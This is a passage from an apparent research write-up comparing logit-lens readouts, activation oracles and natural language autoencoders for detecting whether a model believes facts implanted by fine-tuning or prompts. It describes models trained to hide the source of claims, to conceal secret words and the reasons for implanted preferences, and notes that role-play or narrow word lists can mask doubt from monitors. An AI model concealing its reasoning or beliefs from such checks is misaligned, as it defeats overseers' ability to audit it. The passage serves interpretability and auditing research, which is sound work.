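In the cake example, when the original model reads a tag giving 450°F, its activations would tend to decode into words like "wrong". When a copy with the claim implanted reads the same tag, almost no such words would appear. Both models have the claim in their context, so the difference must come from their weights. The implanted copy would still tend to react to a false claim about Roman concrete (fourth row), so fine-tuning has not simply stopped it from registering falsehoods.

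The prompt-conditioned model, which learned from documents about many tagged facts, barely distinguished false facts from true ones, both before and after reinforcement learning taught it to stop naming the tag. The lens can therefore separate a prompted fact from an implanted one only when the model receiving the prompt hasn't had this kind of training.

These are averages over facts that vary widely in plausibility. An egregious claim like 450°F probably produces more words of doubt than average, and an event after the knowledge cutoff probably produces fewer.

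### Why the truth probe gave a different answer

Slocum and colleagues' ordinary truth probe tended to score both prompted and implanted facts as true, except for egregious ones. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement.

One is how persuasive the prompt was. A bare fact in a tag gives a model less reason to accept it than Slocum and colleagues' persuasive system prompts did. Running the lens on those prompts would show whether they also reduce the words of doubt.

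The lens readings at the close of the tag also came before any question, while the probe was applied at the end of a question and its proposed answer, when the model had already combined the prompt with the question. A model could represent 450°F as wrong when it first processes the figure and later represent it as the answer this conversation calls for.

The methods may also measure different things. A truth probe can track whichever answer the context favours, while the lens is meant to detect a tendency to call something false. A prompted model could favour the context's answer and still tend to call it false, much as an actor can know the next line and also know that it is untrue.

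The probe results came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the lens results from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two used different sets of facts. The results may not disagree about egregious facts, since the probe also did not score those facts as true very often when they were supplied in the prompt.

### Refitting the lens and removing the tag

An outdated lens doesn't explain the trained models' near-zero scores. Fine-tuning might have moved the model's representation of "wrong" to a direction that the original lens no longer decodes. The trained models would then score near zero even if they still represented the fact as false. But when Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, the scores for false and true facts in the tag still differed by at most 0.004.

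They also took plain false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection and put them in the system prompt, with and without the tag.

| Model | Inside the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Trained models | 0.00–0.01 | 0.31–0.34 |

Training had removed about four-fifths of the score even without the tag, so the models had become less likely to register falsehoods in a system prompt generally, although the training was supposed to apply only to tagged facts. Inside the tag, almost none of the score was left. The general decline accounts for much of that low score, and the tag accounts for the rest.

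Falsity scores may have declined similarly in the single-fact models. These models averaged 0.324 on facts implanted in other models, compared with the original model's 0.534 on false facts, although the two averages may not cover the same facts. Single-fact training had also made models more likely to accept invented names as real.

### Does doubt predict which facts the model gives up?

If the falsity score measures doubt, a model should give up facts with higher scores more readily. Sutradhar and Roger checked this on 80 facts, with four push-back conversations for each. They used the scores from the models' answers, not those from the close of the tag.

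As expected, the original model had the highest falsity score and almost never held on to the false fact, while the trained models had low scores and held on to it about half the time. But this compares only three models, and training could have both lowered the score and made the models hold on to the false fact more often, without one change causing the other.

Comparing facts within a single model is a better test. Sutradhar and Roger used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the model always holds facts with higher falsity scores less often, and 0 if there is no such relation.

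| Model | Correlation (95% interval) | AUROC, facts never held against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | +0.03 (−0.20 to +0.26) | 0.47 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | −0.37 (−0.53 to −0.16) | 0.79 |

Before reinforcement learning, the score did not predict which facts the model would give up. Afterwards, when a fact the model never held was paired with one it sometimes held, the never-held fact had the higher score in 79% of possible pairs. The original model held too few facts for this comparison.

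It isn't clear why the relation appeared only after reinforcement learning. One guess is that the earlier model often gave up a claim because it had openly attributed it to the prompt, regardless of its doubts. Training against such remarks could have removed that reason, making doubt matter more. Four conversations per fact give only a coarse measure of how firmly the model holds it. Even the later correlation is modest, so a low doubt score for the 450°F claim would be weak evidence that the model will defend it.

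### What a silent readout can hide

A score near zero means only that the listed words rarely reached the top ten. A word that consistently ranked eleventh wouldn't count. The lens also scores single tokens, while many ideas take several to express. If a model's doubt about 450°F took the form of the correct answer, 350°F, the falsity score would miss it.

The most worrying gap is that the word lists may miss pretence. Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude models play a different character, the lens can show "fictional" while the model gives its answer. The English list that Sutradhar and Roger used includes neither "fictional" nor "pretend". Their Chinese list does include words for "fake" and "myth", but a model that treats the tag as a cue to play a role could still score close to zero. An experimenter could check by telling the original model to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F.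 If its score also fell to nearly zero, a low score would be no evidence against role-play, and the list would need words for fiction and acting.

The choice of words can greatly change the result. Donnelly and colleagues tested the lens on the model they had trained to put a section sign in its answer when it recognises an evaluation. They tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began its reasoning. One readout had a median AUROC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, which is close to chance. Another, which used a longer list of words about evaluation and subtracted the score for words about ordinary use, reached 0.717. This was the best of 22 readouts, so luck may explain part of its lead. It was also still near chance on one of the four sets. Recognising a test differs from doubting a fact, but a short word list could miss much of either.

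Doubt may also appear only when something prompts the model to check, as it did when Slocum and colleagues asked their model with the false law of gravity to find errors. A reading taken after the model had only read the law might have shown no doubt, so it would be useful to take another just after the request for errors, before the model starts to answer.

None of these readings shows whether the words of doubt affect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this for other concepts by removing lens directions from the activations. When they removed the directions for "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, models sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had otherwise stayed hidden. In the cake example, one could remove the directions for "wrong" and its synonyms from the prompted copy's activations. If the copy then recommended 450°F more often, the doubt had been making that answer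 less likely.

### Asking a second model about the activations

With the lens, someone has to decide in advance which words would count as doubt. An *activation oracle* avoids this by answering questions about activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They give the copy a question containing placeholder tokens, and after its second layer they add the activation to be explained, *v*, at each placeholder:

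*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the placeholder's own activation, and the formula scales *v* to the same length. The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers. Some are about a hidden system prompt, some are yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and others are about which words come just before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on facts implanted by fine-tuning. They invented 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a country of origin, and trained models on 500 synthetic biographies and interviews per person. They gave each trained model only the words "My name is" and a name, then had the oracle answer questions about that person from the model's activations. The text didn't contain the answers, so the oracle had to get them from what fine-tuning had added.

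Oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, was 35%. The oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model during training, so even 14% accuracy shows that they could read some of the implanted information. But the fine-tuned open-weight models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, so an oracle's failure to find a fact is poor evidence that the fact is absent. The test also used invented people, about whom the model had no earlier knowledge, so it doesn't show whether an oracle can detect a conflict like the one between 450°F and 350°F.

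Such a conflict also raises the problem that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from an activation and answers from that text instead of reading the model's internal assessment. Given an activation from the end of "Cakes bake at 450°F", the oracle could recover the sentence and use its own knowledge to answer that the claim is false. An oracle made from the original cake model would know the right temperature, so it might attribute its own disbelief to both the prompted and the implanted copy. An oracle made from the implanted copy might instead report that both believe the claim.

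Oracles also often give vague answers or invent details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced these faults by training oracles on better questions and giving them activations from several layers. When an oracle had to name a secret word that a model was hiding, its single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when they kept only cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, but this left just 19.4% of the cases.

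Bauer and colleagues also found that some oracles answer "no" to almost any yes-or-no question. In one test, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Comparing these scores between copies is therefore a better test of whether the cake model represents a claim as false than the oracle's one-word answer.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

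A *natural language autoencoder* needs no question at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns an activation *h* into a short description *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

L = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

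where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. A description does well if it preserves the information needed for rebuilding. Nothing in this error requires the description to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first teach the describing model to write summaries, and penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

They tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper claimed that the models used to score chatbots' answers share 52 unusual preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on most of these preferences and hide why it did so. The autoencoder's training text contained none of the documents, yet its descriptions mentioned the supposed biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, even for general prompts. Auditing agents given these descriptions could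 find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data.

This is good evidence that an implanted subject can appear in the descriptions without anyone asking about it. It is weaker evidence that the model accepted the paper as real, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the autoencoder from the trained model itself, so the model writing the descriptions had learned the same false claims. The layer also mattered, as descriptions from an autoencoder at a later layer mentioned particular preferences but never the general idea of biased scoring.

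An autoencoder built from the original model would not share the implanted claim, but it would have to still work on the fine-tuned model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested this on four models and their fine-tuned versions in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The autoencoders usually rebuilt activations about as accurately after light fine-tuning, but failed on a version of Qwen that had been trained extensively on code. Among the lightly tuned models, accuracy fell most for Llama 3.3 70B, the model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted most of their facts.

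They also subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and asked for a description of the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one, though a few common words, such as "book", appeared for nearly every model. A secret word is a simpler target than a false claim, because finding it doesn't require knowing whether the model accepts a claim as true.

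In the cake example, a description might mention professional baking and a mistaken temperature. The mention of baking would be more reliable, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions are more often right about general themes than about details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, so a single mention of an error at "450°F" is weak evidence unless the descriptions of the tokens around it mention the error too.
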